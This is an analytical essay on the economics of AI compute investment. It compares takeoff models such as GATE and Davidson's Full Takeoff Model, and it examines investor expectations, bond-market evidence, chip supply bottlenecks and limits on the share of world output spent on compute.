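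The last row of the table is a second solution of the same equation. If everyone expects capital to grow at 98% a year, they expect next year's revenue to be 2.67 times this year's, the industry spends $1.28 per dollar of capital, and capital does grow at 98%. Either expectation is correct if enough people hold it, so the technology alone doesn't determine the growth rate.

Small forecasting errors shrink near the 46% rate but grow near the 98% rate. Suppose investors revise their forecast each time to match the growth they have just seen. If they begin by expecting 70%, capital grows at 67%, and further revisions bring them down to 46%. If they begin by expecting 110%, capital grows at 114%, and each revision takes them higher. The 98% rate is therefore a tipping point, and an industry is unlikely to stay there.

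As the lead gets longer, the two rates move closer together, and they meet at about 65% when T is about 1.05 years. With any longer lead, no steady rate exists, because growth always exceeds what investors expect. If the lead is 1.2 years, for example, investors who expect 60% growth cause 69%. When no steady rate exists, something outside the equation has to determine growth, either the money that financiers will advance or the chips and power that suppliers can deliver.

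The rough values from OpenAI and Anthropic gave a much lower loop strength, about 0.15. At that level, doubling compute capital every year costs 6.6 times what revenue can pay for. If revenue also doubles every year, it grows 6.6-fold in 2.7 years, so investors would have to base their spending on the revenue they expect 2.7 years ahead. That lead is plausible for companies that arrange compute years in advance. But with the same lead, capital could instead shrink by 22% a year, and investors who expected that decline would also be right.

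Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, also has an economy with more than one possible future, but getting to the better one takes a mistake. In his model, AI shifts income toward owners of capital, who save more of it. Their saving lowers interest rates, so a large stock of AI capital can sustain itself once it exists. But investors who value capital correctly while the stock is small won't build enough to get there. He writes

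perceived return = realized return + x

where x is an error in investors' beliefs. When x is positive, asset prices rise and investment speeds up. The error eventually disappears, but if investors have installed enough capital by then, the economy stays in the high-capital state. The figures in his paper are illustrative, so they don't tell us how large or long-lasting the error has to be. The small model lets investors reach 98% growth without any error because nothing in it makes money more expensive during a boom. In Caballero's model the boom itself raises interest rates.

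### GATE's planner with doubts

*GATE* has an optional uncertainty add-on that falls between waiting and perfect foresight. The default planner knows exactly how the automated share of tasks, f, will rise with training compute, C. With the add-on, the planner considers several possible curves. One of them continues to full automation, and each of the others stops at its own ceiling, ζ (zeta). In simplified notation, curve number i is

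f_i(C) = the smaller of f(C) and ζ_i

The planner gives each curve a probability G_i and chooses the plan x, meaning all of its spending decisions, that maximizes expected utility:

G_1 × U(x, f_1) + G_2 × U(x, f_2) + …

U(x, f_i) is the total utility of plan x if curve i is the true one. All the curves agree at first, so early results can't distinguish between them. When automation passes a ceiling, the planner drops that curve and scales up the rest:

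new G_i = old G_i / total old probability of the curves that remain

Suppose the planner starts with a 30% probability that AI stalls at 30% of tasks, 30% that it stalls at 60%, and 40% that it can do everything. Once AI does more than 30% of tasks, the last two probabilities rise to 43% and 57%, and the planner recalculates its spending.

Doubt reduces spending in two ways. Chips bought for full automation are worth less if AI stalls, which lowers the average payoff. The planner is also risk-averse, so it gives more weight to consumption given up for nothing if AI stalls than to an equal gain if full automation arrives.

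In the published run with this add-on, Potlogea and Ho gave even odds to full automation and to a ceiling of 30% of tasks. Together with the R&D wedge, this uncertainty caused most of the drop in initial AI investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%. The planner would still invest around $16 trillion in 2025, despite believing there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. Full automation is worth so much in GATE that a 50% chance of it justifies most of the spending. Potlogea and Ho report only this one set of odds, so it isn't clear how pessimistic the planner would have to be for its spending to fall to realistic levels.

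The planner's uncertainty is also limited to where automation will stop. It knows how much compute each step before that point will take. Because the true curve always reaches full automation, the only possible surprise is that automation goes further than the planner expected.

This planner learns from observed automation and ignores profits. If AI took over a third of all tasks while its sellers lost money, the planner would become more confident and spend more, whereas real investors might well lose confidence and spend less. Learning is also expensive in GATE, because the planner finds out about a ceiling only by training an AI large enough to pass it. In Potlogea and Ho's run, it has to scale up training almost 5,000-fold to get past 30% of tasks and learn which curve is right.

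### Thresholds and perfect foresight on the same question

Under Davidson's threshold rule, investors don't look ahead until wake-up and are committed to investing afterward. The nearest equivalent in the small model is an industry that spends in line with current revenue up to some point and then looks a year ahead. If it switches halfway through the 10,000-fold increase (after the first 100-fold), the increase takes 10.9 years, compared with 12.6 years if it never looks ahead and 9.1 years if it always does.

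With Davidson's default threshold of 6%, the switch comes before takeoff begins at 20%, so investors' earlier lack of foresight delays takeoff without slowing it. Moving the threshold to 3% or 10% would mainly change when takeoff begins. The threshold would greatly affect takeoff speed only if it were well above 20%. It isn't among the seven inputs that Davidson lists as most important.

GATE's planner has perfect foresight, so it doesn't wait for revenue before investing, and this can start the boom years earlier. The first 230-fold increase in training automates nothing new, so investors who waited for new automation to bring in revenue would have no reason to raise spending during it. With flat spending, and chips and algorithms improving at the rates used in the table, that increase would take about ten years. GATE's planner could achieve it in little more than one year by diverting the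 world's existing AI chips to training. Most of this gap comes before takeoff, because once AI starts to automate more tasks, investors who wait have returns to respond to and behave more like those who anticipate them.

### The value of waiting, and what rivals do to it

Investors who wait for revenue may be acting sensibly. When a company can't reverse an investment, it may do better to delay even a project that looks profitable. For example, it can't get its money back from a data center that ends up half empty.

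Suppose a company can build a data center for $10 billion. It will be worth either $16 billion or $6 billion, with equal probability, depending on demand that will become clear within a year. Building now gives an expected gain of $1 billion. If the company waits, it can build only if demand turns out to be high. It then gains $6 billion half the time, for an average of $3 billion, or about $2.7 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Waiting is worth more because it avoids the possible $4 billion loss. If the company could resell the data center at cost, it could avoid that loss without waiting and should build immediately.

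Chow, Halperin and Mazlish mention a related result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. When adoption of a technology is irreversible and the technology might cause a disaster, the best policy is to adopt it gradually and take a "wait-and-see" approach. That result is about regulation, but it depends on the same asymmetry, which is that a step can be delayed but not undone.

A rival can make waiting much less attractive. If a competitor might take the whole opportunity during the year of delay, the $2.7 billion shrinks in proportion to that chance. Once the chance exceeds 63%, building now is better. The company then builds without knowing any more about demand, and its competitors can reason the same way. In the small model, the value of waiting lowers T and rivalry raises it.

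The forum post *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicting that "there will be overbuild" and that everyone would race anyway. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a race between households. When AI arrives in the model, wages go to whoever controls the AI systems, and richer households control more of them, so households rush to build up wealth beforehand. In the baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16%. Actual rates are far lower, so if a race is under way, it seems to involve companies more than households.

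Being ready early is also valuable if demand might jump before a company can expand. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, model an AI sector whose productivity can suddenly jump by a factor of 2.7. Firms have to install next year's capital before they know whether the jump will happen. In the simplest version of the model, the possibility of a jump multiplies the expected return on an extra dollar of capital by

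1 − p + p × 2.7^(1 − α)

where p is the probability of a jump and α is capital's share of income in the sector. With α at one-third (an illustrative choice) and p at 50%, this equals 1.47, and a firm would hold 78% more capital than if no jump were possible. In this version, firms look only one period ahead. When Wachter and Wachter add adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand quickly, investment depends on the whole expected path. A firm that can't expand overnight has to start before it needs the capacity, which weakens the case for waiting.

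### Evidence from interest rates

How far ahead investors look is hard to observe directly, but long-term bond prices depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make stocks worthless and faster growth might raise or lower their prices.

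Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link between growth and interest rates in two ways. In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results when they used inflation forecasts to estimate real rates in 89 countries. In the forum post that preceded their paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

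Real rates have risen since. In a March 2026 interview, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He thought this was still far below what markets would demand if they were confident of 30% growth in the coming decades. By August the 30-year rate was around 3%, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The 10-year real rate was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

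The test is good at ruling out certainty of explosive growth but poor at detecting a moderate probability of it. Suppose consumption per person grows 2% a year for the next 20 years and 30% a year for the following ten. With GATE's preference setting (η = 1.45), certainty of this path would raise the 30-year real rate by about 13.5 percentage points, a 50% probability by about 2.3 points, and a 10% probability by only about 0.3. The effect shrinks this quickly because a bond's price depends on the average value of its payment across scenarios, and the scenario without a boom accounts for most of that average. Today's rates are therefore hard to reconcile with confident expectations of explosive growth, but they could easily include a 10% chance of it. Halperin says that even 5% growth would be hard to detect.

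Some economists dispute whether transformative AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the kind of growth. If growth brought cures for diseases that are now untreatable, a dollar could be more useful in the future than today, and people might save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by Maresca that models people who differ in what they own. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, while the extra return that investors require on stocks climbs from 6% to over 20%. Rates rose sharply in his earlier model of a race for wealth, so the prediction depends heavily on what a model assumes about who gains from AI.

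### How bonds react to AI news

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If AI progress raised expected growth, yields should have risen after impressive releases. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

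In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi use, each release lowers expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If those effects added up, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe during an AI investment boom. They consider other explanations, such as AI gains going to wealthy people who save a lot. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favors a different explanation, that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. It reports that the 10-year yield fell by 0.066 points in the three days surrounding 17 AI events, and that expected inflation fell too.

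The result also depends on which model releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, adds open-weight models and finds that long-term yields move in the opposite direction after their release, so the total effect of AI news may be smaller. Yields may respond differently because open models leave less profit for AI companies and more of the benefit for everyone else, but yields alone can't confirm this.

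AI news also does not explain why rates have risen. Many estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in the estimated rate over the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

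AI could still be raising rates through borrowing, which builds up gradually and needn't coincide with a model release. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, twice the total for all of 2025, and that investors see this as a leading cause of higher yields. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because the 10-year yield that markets expected ten years ahead didn't decline when AI stocks fell sharply in early November. One week is weak evidence, though, and companies that have already planned their data centers don't stop borrowing because their shares drop. If borrowing is the cause, high rates would reflect AI companies' spending plans more than savers' growth expectations. They would also make it more expensive to spend ahead of revenue.

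Wachter and Wachter infer expectations from spending. They assume that firms invest until the last dollar just pays for itself, and calculate that productivity would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 to justify the capital expenditure projected for 2027. Depending on whether further jumps follow, this adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth over the years to 2030. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because the same uncertainty that makes AI investment attractive also makes people want safe assets. Large investments based on expected returns are therefore compatible with observed interest rates. But if firms are building to keep up with rivals, or have misjudged demand, their spending is higher than AI's likely earnings justify.

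## From dollars to chips: supply limits and rising costs

Chip factories can deliver only a limited number of chips in a given year, however much investors spend on AI. If every buyer's budget doubles and output rises by a third, the average price rises by 50%, and much of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more chips. The compute bought can still more than double if the new chips are 1.6 times as fast as the old ones. Spending, chip output and compute therefore often grow at quite different rates.

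Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but the later chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar. A buyer who spent six times as much in 2022 as in 2016 got the same number of chips but about 100 times the computation.

Chip output responds slowly to spending because a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Fabs need workers with rare skills, lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes, and clean rooms, because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Finished chips then need data centers and electricity. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that the hyperscalers'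 spending of around $600 billion included a lot of set-up costs for capacity that would not open that year.

The models differ in what they assume happens when investors decide to spend twice as much on chips.

| Model | Result of doubling the money for chips |
|---|---|
| Small model and proportional rule | Twice as many chips |
| Full Takeoff Model | No change, because the preset growth rate already describes chip production |
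| GATE | More chips, but far fewer than twice as many |

### GATE's adjustment costs

In *GATE*, compute costs more the faster the planner expands it. The formula for this adjustment cost is

I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((a × I_q × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1)

I_Q is what the planner pays, and I_q is what the same chips would cost at the normal price. Q is the existing stock of compute in FLOP per year, and H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys at the normal price. The timescale a, in years, sets how soon fast expansion becomes expensive, and the exponent χ sets how steeply the cost then rises.

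If x stands for the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average price, as a multiple of the normal one, is

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

The mildest settings in Epoch's suggested ranges are a = 1 and χ = 3. With these, doubling the stock in a year costs (2³ − 1) / 3, or about 2.3, times the normal price per unit. The defaults, a = 2 and χ = 4, make expansion much more expensive.

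| Chips added in a year, as a share of the stock | Price multiple, a = 1 and χ = 3 | Price multiple, defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 200% | 4.3 | 39 |

At the default settings, a planner who is already adding 100% a year to the chip stock and doubles the budget gets only 28% more chips. This greatly weakens the effect of the planner's early spending. If GATE's starting stock is the 10²⁸ FLOP a year it has for running AI, the planner's 125-fold increase in investment would at first raise the rate of chip purchases only about fourfold, even if all the money went to hardware.

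The default timescale comes from a sample of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. There is less evidence for the exponent. Epoch uses 2 for ordinary capital and chose a higher value for compute because the chip supply chain is hard to expand, but it did not estimate that value from prices.

Epoch AI's documentation also misstates the size of adjustment costs. It says that with a quadratic exponent and a timescale of one year, a planner who invests 100% of the stock's value in a year loses around 70% of the money to these costs. The formula gives a loss of 27%, so 70% is roughly the share left after adjustment costs. With the default settings, the loss is 63%.

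Recent growth suggests that the defaults are too steep, at least for now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. To grow that fast while also replacing 30% of the stock, buyers would have to add chips at a rate of about 126% a year. At that rate, the default formula gives 15 times the normal price, far more than buyers have actually paid. One reason for the gap is that GATE takes its normal price from the H100, an Nvidia chip that sold for around $40,000 when AI companies were already expanding fast, so it probably counts part of the cost of fast growth twice. AI companies have also taken factory capacity from makers of phones and other products, which they won't be able to do forever.

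The formula also works poorly in a severe shortage, because it assumes the planner can always get more chips immediately by paying more. CNAS reports that long-term contracts tie up so much logic and memory capacity that buyers can't get more at any price.

### How fast chips wear out

In GATE, the stock of compute changes each year by the chips added minus depreciation:

dQ/dt = I_q × H − 0.3 × Q

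At 30% a year, half of the original stock is gone after 2.3 years. Epoch bases the rate on Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics chips. Its chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, although replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three. The paper says the rate reflects obsolescence as well as failure, but the evidence covers only failures on one machine with old hardware.

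GATE correctly omits obsolescence, because an outdated chip still performs as many operations as before. The small model measures capital in dollars, so obsolescence matters there. Epoch AI's research on chip lifespans gives a rough idea of how quickly chips become obsolete. Developers published the last frontier model trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs.

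Shortages slow this kind of depreciation, because owners keep old equipment when they can't replace it. CNAS reports that Meta extended the planned life of some older data centers, and that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years before. If scarcity cut d in the small model from 0.3 to 0.15, compute capital would grow at 33% a year instead of 18%. Part of that growth, though, would come from higher prices for existing chips rather than more computing.

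### How Davidson reached 22%

Davidson's 22% is a growth rate for chip production because he assumes that production, rather than willingness to pay, limits the world's compute supply after wake-up. The Full Takeoff Model leaves out price rises, so it would show spending growing at 22% even if prices grew at 20% and buyers' actual spending grew at 42%.

The *Takeoff speeds report* uses four kinds of evidence to estimate how fast the world could expand production if it tried hard. One is the revenue of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips.

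| Evidence | Growth rate | What Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He left out the first row, which he found least informative because weak demand had held the industry back. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%.

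None of the three is a close match. TSMC can hire experts from its rivals, which the world as a whole can't do, and its workforce grew at only 8% a year. Davidson doubts that 30% growth in output can last long without faster hiring. Wartime governments refitted existing factories to make munitions, which isn't possible for advanced chips. The figure for fabs assumes that the world can double its number of fabs in the time it takes to build one, two to five years, and he says this seems aggressive.

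Davidson calls the estimates in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says the question of how fast chip production can grow deserves much more attention than he gave it.

### Growth since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the AI computing power that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If the chips now being sold have improved at the same rate, the number sold each quarter has grown by about 56% a year. The table compares this with measures of general chip production.

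| Measure | Yearly increase | Instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's production capacity, historically | 5–9% | 5–9% |
| Davidson's rate for chips after wake-up | 25% | 22% |
| TSMC's revenue in dollars, 2026 | 44% | 36% |
| Number of AI chips sold, rough estimate | 56% | 45% |
| AI computing power sold | 150% | 92% |

The revenue figure is TSMC's own forecast, reported by Chen (2026) in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*. The capacity figure comes from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reported in Korean by 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. If capacity is still growing at roughly that pace, most of TSMC's revenue growth comes from more valuable chips and higher prices, and little from additional wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut.

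The number of AI chips has therefore grown about twice as fast as Davidson expected the number of all chips to grow after wake-up, partly because AI chips have displaced other kinds. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, which makes processors. But they used over 90% each of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, and the advanced packaging that joins this memory to processors.

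AI companies have almost no one left to outbid for packaging and memory, so further growth has to come from new capacity. They can still take a larger share of advanced logic production. If the number of AI chips kept growing by 56% a year, each chip used the same amount of silicon, and total capacity grew by 7% a year, AI would use all advanced logic production in five to six years. After that, the number of AI chips could grow no faster than advanced logic production, and even 22% annual growth in that production looks ambitious given TSMC's history.

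Measured growth in AI chip supply depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. In January, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put the world's total AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents.

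### The tightest constraints in 2026

The bottleneck has changed several times. CNAS says packaging held back AI chips in 2023 and electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production by late 2025. By spring 2026, CNAS considered logic and memory together the main limit on the whole buildout.

The effect on prices is clearest in memory. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose more than 600% in 2025. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and laptops. The chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

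Among logic chips, supply is tightest for TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which makes the most advanced AI chips. Those production lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at 100% or more by the end of the year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. AI can strain this process while using only 12% of all advanced logic production, because "advanced logic" also includes older processes. Packaging shortages have eased but can still limit production, and they reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million.

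The shortage has lasted longer than TSMC expected. In April, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said supply would not catch up with demand until 2027. By October, 박 reports, the company expected 2027 to be even tighter than 2026. It said demand exceeded supply even after it checked whether customers had the money, data centers and electricity to use the chips. It had also sent a team to the United States to look at power supplies and construction. TSMC had a reason to sound confident, since chip stocks were falling that day, but it also kept its plan to spend $60 to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026.

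Power could become the main limit again. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so if new compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the electricity needed to run each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold. The constraints also affect one another. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand.

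### More optimism, higher prices

Suppose factories can make only 10 million AI chips a year, whatever the price, and buyers have $300 billion to spend. The chips sell for $30,000 each. If investors become more hopeful and raise the total to $450 billion, the price rises to $45,000, chip makers receive another $150 billion, and the world gets no more compute.

Investors' foresight matters much less in the small model when chip supply is limited. This table repeats the earlier calculation of how long a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes, but limits how fast the number of chips can grow. The limit is either 45%, the recent growth rate for AI chips, or 22%, Davidson's figure.

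| Spending follows revenue from | No supply limit | Chips grow at most 45% | Chips grow at most 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ago | 13.7 years | 13.7 years | 13.7 years |
| Now | 12.6 years | 12.6 years | 12.6 years |
| Half a year ahead | 11.6 years | 11.6 years | 12.0 years |
| One year ahead, lower rate | 9.1 years | 9.2 years | 12.0 years |
| One year ahead, higher rate | 6.0 years | 9.2 years | 12.0 years |

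Without a limit on chip growth, the scenario with the most optimistic investors finishes almost eight years before the one with the most cautious. Capping chip growth at 22% cuts the difference to less than two years. Pessimism can still slow takeoff, because investors don't have to buy all the chips that factories can make.

Chip makers' results fit this account, though not perfectly. TSMC's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 69% higher than a year earlier, on revenue that rose 51% in Taiwan dollars. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) notes that the company's gross margin fell from the previous quarter as it shipped more chips made with its new 2-nanometer process. TSMC also charges less than it could. According to CNAS, the company reserves capacity for dependable customers such as Apple even when that means lower prices, and it reportedly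 turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity. Some of the gain from scarcity therefore goes to chip designers and cloud companies that already have an allocation.

AI companies lose sales when they can't get chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that if OpenAI and Anthropic had twice as much compute, their revenue would quadruple. That would imply an elasticity E of 2, far above the 1.02 suggested by OpenAI's past growth. Huang sells the chips, so his estimate is not neutral. But Anthropic has limited customers' use at peak hours, so some demand is clearly unmet.

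During a shortage, the expectations that matter most are those of the few companies that build fabs. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as AI spending rose sharply. They had overbuilt after the pandemic, when customers ordered more chips than they needed, and memory makers were losing money. Wei has said he is "very nervous about" AI demand because building too much would be a disaster for TSMC.

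High prices eventually bring more supply. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October call, reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, including another 3-nanometer fab in Taiwan. TSMC added that fab because of strong demand, and it should begin volume production in the first half of 2028.

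## Ceilings on the share of world output spent on AI compute

A model with preset growth rates needs a ceiling on compute spending, because that spending can't grow faster than the world economy forever. The hyperscalers' projected spending of $770 billion for 2026 is about 0.6% of a gross world product (GWP) of roughly $120 trillion. Under the Full Takeoff Model's rule for the years after wake-up, spending grows at 22% a year while GWP grows at 3%, so compute's share of GWP grows at 19% and doubles every 3.6 years. Starting from 0.6%, the world would be spending its entire output on compute in about 27 years.

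Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as GWP. In the Full Takeoff Model, this always lowers spending growth by 19 percentage points, because faster GWP growth adds to spending growth one for one. Spending growth falls from 22% to 3% if GWP grows at 3%, and from 49% to 30% if AI has raised GWP growth to 30%. At the ceiling, AI still raises output and therefore spending, but the share of GWP that investors are willing to spend stops rising.

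GATE does not need a preset ceiling because its planner also values consumption. With the default preferences, cutting everyone's consumption to a tenth of its level makes the next dollar of consumption 28 times as valuable. Each further cut therefore requires a higher return on investment, but adjustment costs lower the return on chips as the planner buys them faster, so it stops well short of investing everything. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI says compute investment may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. It also calls the default run's immediate jump to 20% unrealistic.

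### The limits in each model

| Model | Limit | Spending it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 1% of US GDP, or about 0.25% of GWP | Largest training run |
| Full Takeoff Model | 10% of GWP | All compute |
| Full Takeoff Model | 10% of the world's yearly compute, or about 1% of GWP | Largest training run |
| Erdil's equation | 10 to 20% of GWP | Everything devoted to improving AI |
| GATE | None preset | All AI investment |

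In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows at 3% a year. The economy grows at about the same rate, so the run's share of output is effectively capped. The Full Takeoff Model allows a run to take up a share of world output four times as large. *Takeoff speeds report* defends the higher figure by arguing that earlier systems will already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time anyone trains an AI capable of every cognitive task.

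The limit of 10% of world compute assumes a developer uses 30% of the world's chips for four months. The draft calls this somewhat aggressive. The amount of compute the limit allows depends on which chips are counted. An estimate that Davidson commissioned put the world's yearly capacity at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for discrete graphics chips, and about ten times that with processors in phones and similar devices included. He thinks either number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

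A developer could reach this limit while the world was still spending very little on AI. *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one company or government buys most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year and makes its largest training run 100 times bigger. In 2022, when the AI chip market was about $20 billion, buying most of that year's AI chips would have cost around 0.01% of GWP.

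Erdil's limit comes from the effect of a spending rush on input prices. In his equation, if AGI arrived today, the singularity would follow in eight months if spending started at 100% of world output, in about a year and a half if it started at 20%, and in about two years if it started at 10%. The equation doesn't restrict the share after the start.

The Full Takeoff Model leaves out such price increases. If a surge in demand doubled the price of chips, actual spending at the model's 10% ceiling would be 20% of GWP.

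### Why the draft also mentions 30%

The draft gives the ceiling as 10% of GWP, or about $10 trillion, but the question in the next sentence is "Why 30%?" A footnote also refers to an earlier assumption that the world might spend 30% of GWP on compute, which would put 3% of GWP into a single training run. In the section on hardware research, chip revenue grows toward $30 trillion a year.

According to Davidson's published summary, which has the current figure, spending on the largest training run stops rising at about 1% of world GDP. With a tenth of all compute going to that run, the ceiling on total compute spending is about 10% of world GDP.

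The ceiling on hardware research fell by the same factor, from 3% of GWP in the draft to 1% in the summary. In the draft, Davidson derives it from chip revenue, which he assumes is six times research spending, though his own figures of $550 billion and $70 billion give a ratio closer to eight. Revenue of $30 trillion would then imply $5 trillion of research, which he halves to $2.5 trillion because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research. Cutting the revenue to a third also cuts the research ceiling to a third, so he probably revised the two together. At 17% growth, research spending would rise from $70 billion to the old ceiling in about 21 years and to $1 trillion in about 16.

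Research also becomes more attractive as compute spending approaches its limit. Davidson points out in the draft that if a developer is about to spend $1 trillion on a training run, it is worth spending $500 billion on research that doubles the compute each dollar buys.

### Could compute take over the wage bill?

The main argument for a ceiling as high as 10% is that the world already spends a much larger share of output on human labor. *Takeoff speeds report* says that about 60% of GDP goes to wages (elsewhere, about half), and that when AI does the work of human brains, the world might pay a comparable share to rent the chips AI runs on. Davidson lowers this to 10% because running AI has other costs and the world may pay less for AI than it now pays people. He doesn't calculate the reduction, so 10% is better read as a guess.

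Falling prices are the most obvious problem for the argument. Davidson estimates that computing equivalent to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, based on a chip that rented for $1 an hour and had a tenth of the brain's estimated speed. Average pay worldwide is around $7 an hour (assuming a year of 2,000 hours), so replacing all human work with AI at 2022 prices would have cost more than paying the people who do it. If FLOP per dollar grows at 25% a year, the same computing costs 82 cents an hour after ten years, and replacing all human work would take about 6% of GWP. If algorithms also improve at 30% a year, it would take about 0.3%. Spending could then reach 10% of GWP only if the world wanted more than 30 times as much work as people do today.

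It might well want that much, but the extra work would be worth less per hour as long as some tasks still needed people. The next table shows estimates of the most customers would pay for automated work, as a share of GWP. The estimates use Davidson's best guess for how easily tasks substitute for one another and assume that human and AI work together always receive half of GWP.

| AI work on each automated task, compared with human work on each remaining task | 50% of tasks automated | 80% automated | 95% automated |
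|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 12% | 28% | 43% |
| 100 times as much | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| 1,000 times as much | 2% | 6% | 19% |

The bottom row may be the most relevant for the later stages. According to Davidson, his best-guess inputs imply that the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time it trains the first one, or thousands per human worker. With AI that abundant, customers would pay less than 10% of GWP for automated work until AI did almost 90% of all tasks. The wage argument therefore supports a high ceiling near full automation, but gives little reason to expect spending at that level when AI does only half of all tasks.

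The table gives AI and people a constant half of output, but scarce physical inputs, such as machines and buildings, could reduce AI's share even at full automation. Davidson's rough guess for the Full Takeoff Model is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GWP only about sixfold. Near that limit, another AI would add almost nothing to output, so nobody would pay much to run it, and more of the income would go to the owners of machines and buildings. *GATE* also lets users include a fixed input, such as land or natural resources, which would hold back growth even after people had built more machines.

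If chips were scarce, compute could instead take a large share of output. A footnote in *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that heavy demand might drive compute prices back up. Customers would then pay a lot for a modest amount of automated work, as in the upper rows of the table.

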